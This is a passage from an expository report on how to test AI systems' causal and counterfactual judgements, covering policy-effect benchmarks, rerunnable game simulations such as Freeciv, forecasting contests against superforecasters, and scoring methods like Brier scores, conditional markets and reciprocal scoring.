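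Taking the majority of the ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive directional questions only from 69% to 71.9%, because a model that was wrong usually gave the same wrong answer each time.

The study is small, and only eight of its directional questions were counter-intuitive. Three people who checked the classification agreed only modestly on what counts as intuitive, with a kappa of 0.32. Some findings are still disputed, including one that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, which differed greatly in accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered 94.3% of the directional questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 51.7%.

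### Designing a study instead of guessing its result

A model can correctly state the direction of a policy's effect without knowing how anyone could establish it. For *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore described real policies and their settings from 744 published studies, hid the study designs, and asked models to propose a way of estimating each policy's effect. Each proposal had to name a method, the variables to measure and the groups to compare, and explain the reasoning. An automated grader compared the proposal with the original design on a 45-point rubric, and Shi and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. To limit how much models could rely on memory, they reported the main results on 74 papers published in 2025.

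GPT-5.1 had the best unaided score, 0.578. It was good at choosing outcomes to measure but picked the original paper's method only 49.3% of the time. Difference-in-differences was the method in 42 of the 74 papers, so always choosing it would have matched the original 57% of the time. Dividing the work among several copies of the model, some of which criticised the others' designs, raised the score to 0.665.

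A design with a low score may still be good, because researchers can often study the same policy in more than one valid way. The 73 teams that analysed the same immigration data, for example, made very different choices. A proposal that differs from the published design could even be better. Evaluators of AI explanations can still borrow the idea by asking a system what evidence would distinguish its account from a rival one, and having specialists judge whether that evidence would do so.

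### Memory and bias in the answer key

All these tests use published studies, which the models may have read during training. A model that remembers a result can answer correctly without understanding the policy, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a question that nobody has answered. To check for memorization in *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues first tested the models on 101 pairs in which the second study appeared after August 2025. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points for closed models and rose by 1.0 for open ones, although some models did much worse, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 21 points. They also asked the models to identify the study behind a question. Closed models could give the title, an author and the journal 22.7% of the time, but identifying the study was not reliably associated with answering correctly.

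These checks suggest that the scores do not come mainly from memory of particular papers. They don't rule out that possibility, because a model might remember that a policy worked without remembering who showed it. Familiarity is also hard to measure. Yanjie He found no link between a study's citation count and the models' accuracy, and the questions the models most often got wrong included one about the very widely cited experiment on daycare fines.

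The published literature is also biased. Suppose that 100 teams study a policy that does nothing, and each uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. About five will find a significant effect by chance. If journals mainly print those five results, an answer key based on published estimates will include an effect that does not exist, and a model trained on the same literature will score well by repeating the mistake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that economists' choices about which questions to study and which results to publish may have contributed to the gap between interventionist and market findings.

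A correct answer about a policy's average effect does not establish what one cause did in a single case. The score also does not depend on the explanation given with the answer. A model could correctly predict that daycare fines increase lateness, wrongly explain that the fines made parents angry, and still receive the same score.

### Predicting experiments before their results are public

A better way to keep a model from answering from memory is to ask about experiments whose results were not public when its training ended. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 American survey experiments and had the model simulate how a representative sample of people would answer under each condition. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 overall and at 0.90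 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still have large errors. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, who discusses the version published in Nature in 2026, notes that GPT-4 similarly ranked treatments well but estimated their effects at about twice their real size. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

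Newer models can also predict the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt scored each one only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. To compare outcomes as different as income and test scores, Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people.

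On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for someone who always predicted no effect and 0.035 for someone who always predicted the average effect in the other papers. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials themselves, because a trial with a limited number of participants measures the true effect imprecisely. On average,

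(forecast − reported effect)² = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error of the trial)².

Subtracting the last term, where the papers gave enough information to do so, reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015 and the error of always predicting no effect from 0.047 to 0.038.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Vivalt took several precautions against leaks, including a search for earlier talks and abstracts that might have revealed a result. The models still beat the simple benchmarks when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had predicted best. But the sample favours studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast, and outcomes that Vivalt could match closely with a result in the finished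 paper.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a close look at two trials that encouraged vaccination against COVID-19, in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. Four open models that the researchers had trained on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, but it may have recalled this figure from the trial's published paper, which came out before the model was trained.

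The researchers then trained the open models on data from a fifth of the trial's participants. The payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in that small group, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points for everyone else. The models had learned the group's chance result along with its real behaviour. Across the five treatments in Sweden, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, no better than the 2.3-point error from predicting no effect for any treatment.

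These models were older and mostly much smaller than the ones Vivalt tested, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies also measure different things. Vivalt averaged over many papers, and much of the total error came from a few badly predicted papers. Batistoni and colleagues point out that average accuracy across studies is little help in deciding whether to trust a prediction about one intervention. Researchers can check a prediction about a new trial by running it, but no trial can check a model's estimate of what rescuing Lehman would have done.

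## Tests in simulated worlds that can be rerun

Researchers can rerun a simulated world as often as they like, which they cannot do with the financial crisis of September 2008. They can change one thing in the simulation and use the result as the ground truth for a counterfactual. If they generate the worlds privately, the outcomes cannot have been in an AI system's training data.

### How the method works

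A strategy game or a computer model of an epidemic follows fixed rules and adds chance by drawing random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the simulation with the same seed repeats its history exactly, and changing the seed produces a different history.

To test counterfactual judgements, researchers run the simulation up to some moment and save its complete state. They make a copy, change one thing, such as the amount of money a country has, and continue running both versions. A forecaster, either a person or an AI system, reads a report on the original world and estimates how the changed one turned out. The researchers compare the estimate with what happened in the changed world. They can observe both potential outcomes, Y₁ and Y₀, which is impossible for a real economy.

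The report can cover the original world's whole history or stop at the moment of the change. A forecaster who reads the whole history, like a historian, knows how events ended and asks how else they could have gone. A forecaster whose report stops at the change doesn't know the outcome in either the original or the changed world, and makes an interventional forecast, P(Y | do(X)).

### The FOCUS programme

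IARPA, which had sponsored Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, proposed a programme of this kind in 2017. According to its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had examined which ways of judging counterfactuals are accurate, even though organisations use such judgements to learn from their mistakes. IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

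One simulation was Civilization V, a computer game about building empires, in which the computer played every side. As Quartz reported in 2020, participants read an account of a game in which the Inca became by far the most powerful empire by turn 500. They then judged whether this would still have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The organisers could find out by rerunning the game without the river. Participants had data from 50 other games but could not run altered versions themselves. Tetlock, who worked on one of the teams, told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that this put participants in much the same position as analysts of real events.

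Four teams competed in the first round. Thirty "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, came first, with accuracy 0.6 standard deviations above that of a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. Members of the public recruited by the research firm Raytheon BBN scored 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, and a team from Charles River Analytics did about as well as the students.

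Expertise in the subject helped less than one might expect. Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V very well forecast it poorly. His colleague Barbara Mellers told Quartz that epidemiologists were "way off" about a simulated epidemic, although they knew the type of model behind it.

Some of the superforecasters started from how often each outcome had occurred in the 50 sample games, then considered the game in question. Others condensed a 57-page report into about 200 words. They also made individual forecasts before discussing them. But the organisers had picked the superforecasters for their past accuracy, so their lead doesn't show how much any technique contributed.

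The teams seem to have published little about which techniques worked. One exception is *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a conference poster about Raytheon BBN's three-person teams. Team members listed at least five causes of an outcome, made a forecast, discussed it and revised it. The poster compared ways of combining their answers. The best method included each person's earlier forecast as well as the revised one, which reduced the error score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted average. Weighting people by their teammates' confidence in them increased the error by 0.0034, and weighting them by their accuracy about factual outcomes increased it by 0.0019. These differences are small and reported without margins of error, but they give no reason to think that the team member others trust most is the most accurate.

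*Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes the five-stage procedure that the Charles River team adapted to five sets of questions. The abstract gives no accuracy figures.

### Freeciv games with a new government or extra gold

Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters in FOCUS, later helped to build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) presents a benchmark based on Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The researchers froze 11 games at turn 60 and gave language models a report on each, including details of governments, treasuries, cities and technologies. The models then forecast the state of the game at seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. They answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities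 at turn 240, and 2,310 questions about quantities.

The researchers scored the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Nine models, which newer ones have since overtaken, averaged between 0.220 (GPT-5.1) and 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). All nine were nearly perfect on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had understood the reports and their errors came from forecasting. People also found forecasting hard, and the combined forecasts of ten participants on 24 questions about quantities were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

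Lee and colleagues also compared the yes-or-no scores with the same models' scores on ForecastBench, which uses questions about real events. The correlation was 0.43 across all horizons, but it varied a good deal by horizon, as these three show.

| Turns ahead | Average Brier score, nine models | Correlation with real-world scores, 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.287 | 0.17 |
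| 210 | 0.264 | 0.48 |

At the two longer horizons, the nine models did worse on average than someone who always said 50%. Scores in the game also correlated at 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so they may agree with real-world forecasting only because more capable models do better at most tasks.

For the causal part of the benchmark, the researchers altered copies of the saved games. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made a baseline forecast without knowing about the change and an informed forecast after learning of it. The "intervention gain" is

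intervention gain = error of baseline forecast − error of informed forecast,

where both errors are distances from the outcome in the changed world. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a treasury will exceed 1,000 gold at turn 120, and raises this to 60% on learning of the extra gold. If the treasury does exceed 1,000 in the changed world, the gain in Brier score is

(0.40 − 1)² − (0.60 − 1)² = 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

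Knowing about the change brought all nine models' forecasts closer, on average, to what happened. The average gains were between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

A model can have a positive gain even if it misjudged the effect. In the example, the treasury might have passed 1,000 without the extra gold. The gold would then have made no difference to the answer, but the model would still gain 0.20 by raising its forecast by 20 points. To test the model's estimate of the effect, researchers would have to compare the change in its forecast with the difference between the two worlds.

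A placebo test checked whether the conditional wording alone altered the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score (higher is less accurate) of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. The wording therefore doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Opus 4.5 may have misjudged how the switch would affect the game, or the changed games may have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as "demonstrations rather than a fully powered intervention benchmark".

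### What a thousand reruns add

The June benchmark compared each forecast with a single continuation of the game, so luck affected the scores. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that says 70% will look wrong in three runs out of ten. Researchers can avoid this by rerunning the saved world with many different seeds. The share of runs in which the event occurs gives its true probability within the simulation. If q is this probability and f is the forecast, the expected Brier score is

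(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. The term (f − q)² is the forecaster's own error. It is 0 for a forecast of 70% and 0.09 for a forecast of 100%.

Reruns can also test claims of inevitability. Suppose an AI system claims that an empire's collapse was inevitable by turn 60. The claim is close to true if the empire collapses in 990 of 1,000 reruns from that turn, but false if it collapses in only 550, even if the explanation makes the collapse seem to follow from earlier events. Researchers can then rerun the simulation from later turns to find out when the collapse did become nearly certain.

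These shares show what tends to follow from a given state of the world, which is not quite the same as what would have happened in one particular run. To find that out, researchers would have to reuse that run's random seed so that chance events stay the same. In many simulations this works only for a short time, because once events diverge, a random number that decided a battle in the original run may decide something unrelated in the altered one.

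In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models on three simulations, rerunning each question's starting point 1,000 times. One simulation followed epidemics in regions of 5,000 people. The models read a report on the first 20 days and predicted how many people would be newly infected by day 40 or day 60, with no vaccine or with 25, 50 or 90% of people vaccinated. Every model that answered all the vaccination questions beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. These models scored about 0.70 on average, compared with 2.86 for the simple forecast (lower is better). But when predicting the epidemic without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used the figures in the same report.

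In Freeciv, the researchers revealed one true fact about the later course of a game and let the models revise their forecasts. Nobody altered the game, so this tests conditional forecasts, P(Y | X). When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But the revisions were often too large or too small, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. Similarly, an explanation of a real event could name a genuine cause but exaggerate its importance.

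The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In a city simulation, they gave events that occurred in about 1.5% of reruns an average probability of between 5 and 30%, depending on the model. Some of this was unavoidable, because the models did not have the rerun results showing that these events were rare. Still, a model that greatly overestimates unlikely outcomes would identify too many near-misses in history.

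### From games to history

Performance in simulated worlds seems related to performance on real events. In the November study, the models' rankings agreed closely with two leaderboards for real-world forecasting (correlations of 0.90 and 0.86) but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). After adjusting for the models' general capability, Lee and colleagues could not distinguish any of the three correlations from zero.

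Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models did worse at predicting quantities in Freeciv 210 turns ahead, apparently because they expected rapid growth to continue. The same happened with real data on American house prices, when models saw unlabelled figures up to December 2005 and predicted the next three years. But in the November study, more capable models did better on Freeciv quantities at every horizon. The two studies used different questions and sets of models, so the reason for the conflict is unclear. The earlier result may have depended on how a few games happened to turn out, since it used only one continuation of each.

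In Tetlock's view, Civilization V resembles the real world in that many causes interact, some developments cannot be reversed, and chance plays a part. But Freeciv also differs greatly from the real world. It has fixed rules and programmed opponents that do not adapt as people would. Its reports track a modest number of quantities, whereas the panic of 2008 depended on thousands of lenders guessing what the government and other lenders would do.

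Freeciv also has no record of human motives. Civilisations in the game go to war because they are programmed to, and they leave no memos or testimony. Much of the dispute over Lehman is about whether officials gave their real reason for refusing a loan, and a model could forecast Freeciv perfectly without being able to judge that kind of question.

Worlds populated by language models could supply motives and documents. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) proposes using them to study questions such as how modernism would have developed without James Joyce. Wilkens acknowledges that researchers can't yet make a model behave as if it had never read a given author. In one study that Wilkens cites, models identified the experiment they were part of in 53% of cases. An AI system might also score well in such a world only because the simulated people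 share its mistaken ideas about how people behave.

### Checking explanations as well as forecasts

FOCUS and ForecastBench-Sim scored forecasts and did not test whether judges could tell a true explanation from a false one. A model can correctly predict the effect of 500 gold while misunderstanding the reason for it. DARPA (2017), the US military's research agency, planned a test closer to explanation, in which one group of researchers would build simulated societies with secret causal rules and another would try to discover them.

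To measure persuasion as well, researchers could add judges. Suppose an empire in a game collapses at turn 150. One AI system blames an empty treasury and another blames a war, and a panel decides which explanation is more convincing. The researchers then rerun the game 1,000 times in each of three versions, with these invented results:

| Version of the game | Runs in which the empire collapses by turn 150 |
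|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% |
| Full treasury | 76% |
| No war | 25% |

The war mattered far more than the treasury, so a panel that preferred the treasury explanation chose the wrong one. With several hundred such cases, researchers could measure how often panels chose the true explanation, and whether they did worse when the false one was better written. Adding documents in which the empire's ministers give false reasons for their decisions would make the test more like history.

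## Testing explanations by the forecasts they yield

Nobody can rerun a financial crisis, but an explanation of one crisis usually has implications for the next. If Lehman's bankruptcy made the 2008 recession severe by frightening short-term lenders, the failure of another large bank without government protection should frighten them too. An evaluator can ask an AI system for forecasts that follow from its explanation, record them with a date, and later compare them with what happens.

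### The case for judging explanations by forecasts

In *Common Sense and Sociological Explanations* (2014), the sociologist Duncan Watts argued that researchers should check whether an explanation also predicts cases that nobody used to construct it. According to Watts, sociologists often accept an explanation because it makes people's behaviour understandable. But a writer who knows how things turned out can nearly always find understandable motives for what people did, so a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that the proposed cause is real.

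Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification", and that one way to get past it is to ask about something nobody knows yet. A system explaining the 2008 crisis can select facts that lead to the known outcome. It can't do this with a forecast made in advance, and hindsight can't sway the grader either.

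Counterfactual claims can rarely be corrected this way. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no, so consistently that the question could have served as a measure of ideology. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died in the 1981 shooting, but no later event could settle their disagreement about what would have happened if he had died.

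Prediction alone is not enough, however. In *Integrating Explanation and Prediction in Computational Social Science* (2021), Hofman, Watts and colleagues point out that researchers who specialise in prediction often rely on correlations that may break down when conditions change. Researchers who study causes, meanwhile, often estimate the effect of one factor without checking how well their model predicts outcomes. The paper recommends combining the two approaches by predicting what will happen in new conditions, including after someone intervenes.

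A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't cause the storm. A true explanation can also fail to predict, as the philosopher Michael Scriven showed with paresis, a brain disease that only untreated syphilis causes. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor would have predicted that a patient with syphilis probably wouldn't get it. If the patient does, the doctor is still right to blame syphilis.

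### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose that a large bank gets into trouble in 2028 and the government guarantees its debts. One AI system attributes the severity of the 2008 crisis to the panic after Lehman. It expects the guarantee to work and gives a 20% chance that another large bank will fail within six months. A second system attributes the severity to losses throughout the banking system and gives a 60% chance. If no other bank fails, their Brier scores (the squared errors of their forecasts) are

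- first system: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
- second system: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

Lower scores are better, so the first system does better, however well the second one writes. If another bank does fail, the first system scores 0.64 and the second 0.16, which puts the second ahead.

One case is weak evidence, because even if 20% were exactly the right probability, another bank would fail one time in five, and the second system would then get the better score. Large banks seldom fail, so evaluators could wait decades for enough cases. Tetlock suggests asking clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. For the bank in 2028, an evaluator could ask how much money investors will withdraw from money market funds in the first week, whether other banks will have to pay more to borrow, and whether companies will lose access to short-term loans. These outcomes would tend to occur together,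 so ten such questions would provide less evidence than ten separate crises.

Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. In the IARPA tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier studies, hardly anyone did much better than chance five years ahead. If an explanation has implications only for the distant future, failed forecasts are weak evidence against it, because forecasters with a correct explanation would probably fail too.

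### How well AI systems now forecast

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, rates forecasters on a scale where a perfect record scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Harford reports ratings of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI forecasters. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special adaptation score just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened would be rated 68.9, which is equivalent to a Brier score of (0.689 − 1)² = 0.097.

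The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is indirect because the AI systems answered different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

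Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions avoid this problem. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup open to both. In the spring of 2026 the best AI system came third, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville has worked with the company that built the system. In September, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

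Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, AI systems that enter forecasts automatically. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each season.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
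| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four professionals still ranked above every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

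A good forecast may not depend on the explanation that comes with it. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet indicates how likely the traders think the event is. ForecastBench gives entrants this price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 442 of the entrants with enough results to test had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after correcting for the number of entrants tested. A system that repeated the price would therefore have done better than most of them. Such a system could attach any explanation to its forecasts, and readers might credit the explanation for the score.

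### Whether better reasons go with better forecasts

Karvetski and colleagues analysed the written reasons of human forecasters of very different skill in *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal about Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* (2022). The most accurate forecasters more often compared the question with similar past cases and weighed considerations on both sides. But a language model can learn to write this way whether or not the reasoning influences its forecast.

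There is less evidence about AI systems. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 yes-or-no questions, with and without recent news reports. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The reports gave the models more material for an explanation, but the published figures, averaged across the four models, show no overall improvement in accuracy.

| Subject (25 questions each) | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
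|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

In one example, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, because such measures usually meet resistance. After reading headlines that called an increase likely, it switched to the wrong answer, though it cited more evidence than before. With only 25 questions per subject, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

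In a survey by Metaculus, recommendations from people who build forecasting bots included reading a bot's reasoning on past questions to find out what to fix. Researchers could also have readers rate the reasons before the outcomes are known, then check whether the forecasts with more convincing reasons were more accurate. They could use Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which publishes forecasts from three AI companies' systems together with their reasons.

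The type of question also matters, because even faulty reasoning has about a 50% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small model to forecast using about 52,000 open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. A language model had written the questions from news articles. The researchers rewarded the forecasting model according to what happened, which, unlike training on human approval, gives a model no reward for merely sounding right.

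With invented figures, suppose that a sound explanation leads to the right answer 80% of the time on either type of question. An unsound one does so 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 5% of the time on open ones. An evaluator who starts out thinking that an explanation is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and then sees one correct forecast, should put the probability that it is sound at

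- after a yes-or-no question: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 62%
- after an open question: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

Both figures assume that the forecast came from the explanation. To check this, an evaluator could give one group of other forecasters the explanation without its forecast, and give a second group a rival explanation. If the first group forecasts better on a large set of questions, the explanation contains information that helps with prediction, but it may still have the causes wrong.

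### A false cause that forecasts well

An explanation can produce the best possible forecasts from the available information and still get the effect of a policy backwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy is weak half the time and strong half the time. The central bank cuts interest rates in 80% of weak periods and 20% of strong ones. The chance that a recession follows is:

| State of the economy | Recession after a cut | Recession without a cut |
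|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 70% |
| Strong | 5% | 10% |

A cut reduces the risk in both states. But because the bank mostly cuts rates when the economy is weak, 80% of cuts happen in weak periods, and the record looks like this:

- P(recession | cut) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%
- P(recession | no cut) = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

If someone imposed the decision regardless of the state of the economy, the risks would be:

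- P(recession | do(cut)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%
- P(recession | do(no cut)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

Suppose two forecasters learn only whether the bank has cut rates. One understands that cuts reduce the risk of recession and that the bank makes them when trouble is coming. The other believes that cuts cause recessions. Both have studied the record, so both forecast a 41% chance of recession after a cut and 22% otherwise. Their expected Brier scores are 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242 after a cut and 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172 without one. Half of all periods have a cut, so each forecaster averages 0.207, and their scores will stay identical however many years the contest runs.

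A forecaster who knows the true effects can even score worse than the one with the false theory. A third forecaster who gave the interventional figures, 27.5% after a cut and 40% without one, would average 0.232. Those figures are correct for what would happen if someone imposed the decision, but the forecasts are scored on what happens when the central bank chooses.

The false theory fails once the evaluator asks about weak and strong periods separately. Someone who thinks that cuts cause recessions should expect recessions in weak periods to be more common after a cut than without one, but the rates were 50% with a cut and 70% without. To run this check, the evaluator must know which other factor matters and have data on it. In September 2008 that factor might have been what officials had read in confidential reports about the banks, and an evaluator without those reports could not separate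 the cases.

### Conditional prediction markets

This problem has become a practical dispute because some people want governments to follow the prices in conditional prediction markets. Such a market could sell a contract that pays $1 if a recession follows a rate cut, with all trades cancelled and refunded if the central bank does not cut rates. A second contract would cover the case without a cut. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system of government in which voters choose the goals and the prices in these markets determine the policies.

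In the example, traders who don't know the state of the economy would price the first contract at about 41 cents and the second at about 22 cents. A central bank that took these prices as advice would stop cutting rates. Recessions would then follow 40% of the time, compared with 31.5% under its old policy and 27.5% if it always cut.

Defenders reply that the prices mislead only when officials know something traders do not. If everyone knows the economy is weak, the prices will be about 50 cents with a cut and 70 cents without, which supports the cut. Moreover, in a futarchy, officials would have no private reasons for the decision, because the prices would determine it.

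The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision. A bet on an option counts only if the market chooses that option, so traders have to consider what the choice would reveal. Suppose the market will favour a cut only if some traders discover hidden losses at the banks. Other traders should then price the contract on a cut as if the banks have hidden losses, even if the cut itself would help. Hanson accepts that this can happen but considers it a minor flaw that better design can fix.

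AI forecasters could answer far more conditional questions than markets do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that markets have been slow to offer these questions, partly because of the refunds. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

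The same experts suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. An AI system would estimate the chance of a recession for every combination of relevant factors, then compare combinations that differ only in whether the bank cut rates. In the interest-rate example, adding one factor, the state of the economy, would be enough. Ten yes-or-no factors would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through without a machine. At least one company is trying something similar, though no study has tested how well it works. The method gives wrong answers if the list of factors omits an important one, and it can also do so if the list includes a consequence of the decision. If rate cuts work by increasing bank lending, for instance, comparing only cases with equal lending would hide their effect. Most of the 1,024 combinations may never occur, so nobody could score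 those forecasts.

### Deciding at random

The proposed remedy for conditional markets is to make some decisions at random. Suppose the central bank announces that it will settle one decision in twenty by tossing a coin, and the market cancels every bet on the other nineteen. The result of a coin toss carries no information about the economy, so traders should price the contracts at 27.5 and 40 cents, which match the true interventional risks.

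Choosing options partly at random also gives traders a reason to forecast honestly. If a market always picks the option with the best forecast, a trader can talk down a good option so that nobody tries it, and the false forecast is never scored. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen and colleagues, 2011) proves that guaranteeing honest forecasts requires giving every option some chance of selection. Payments must also be larger for options that are rarely chosen. For example, a bet that counts only 5% of the time would have to pay twenty times as much as one that always counts.

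Coin tosses may add little risk on average. For a bank that would otherwise always cut rates, a coin toss would prevent the cut in 2.5% of decisions, and each prevented cut would raise the risk of recession by 12.5 percentage points. Averaged over all decisions, the extra risk is about 0.3 points. Officials might still find it hard to explain the decision to people who lost their jobs after a coin toss prevented a cut.

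Random decisions would eventually expose the forecaster who believes that cuts cause recessions. On those decisions, that forecaster's Brier score would average 0.245, compared with 0.220 for someone who gave the correct interventional forecasts. Because luck affects every score, it would take about 140 random decisions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so if it made one decision in twenty at random, this would take about 350 years. Randomising suits organisations that make thousands of similar small decisions, such as which version of a letter to send to taxpayers. It can't help with Lehman, because the decision in September 2008 wasn't made at random.

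### Scoring questions that never resolve

Forecasters can be scored on a question that no event will ever resolve, if the score depends on other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and closer predictions score better.

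Suppose two groups of forecasters try to agree, without communicating, on the probability that the recession would have been milder if the authorities had rescued Lehman. The truth is the most obvious thing for them to agree on. A forecaster who expects the other group to be capable and hardworking has a reason to look for the best-supported answer, because the other group will probably find it too.

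Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In the first, which used questions that did resolve, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people rewarded according to the outcome. This suggests that people who are paid to predict each other's forecasts do try to find the truth. In the second, two groups of skilled forecasters reached similar estimates of how many deaths various policies would prevent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody could check those estimates, so the agreement may reflect good judgement or assumptions that both groups shared.

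The danger is that reciprocal scoring rewards shared errors. Suppose that most forecasters in both groups have read the same persuasive but wrong explanation of the Lehman crisis, and that the other group's median is 80%. One forecaster has found documents that justify only 40%. If the score is the squared distance from the other group's median, the penalties are

- for answering 40%: (0.40 − 0.80)² = 0.16
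- for answering 80%: (0.80 − 0.80)² = 0

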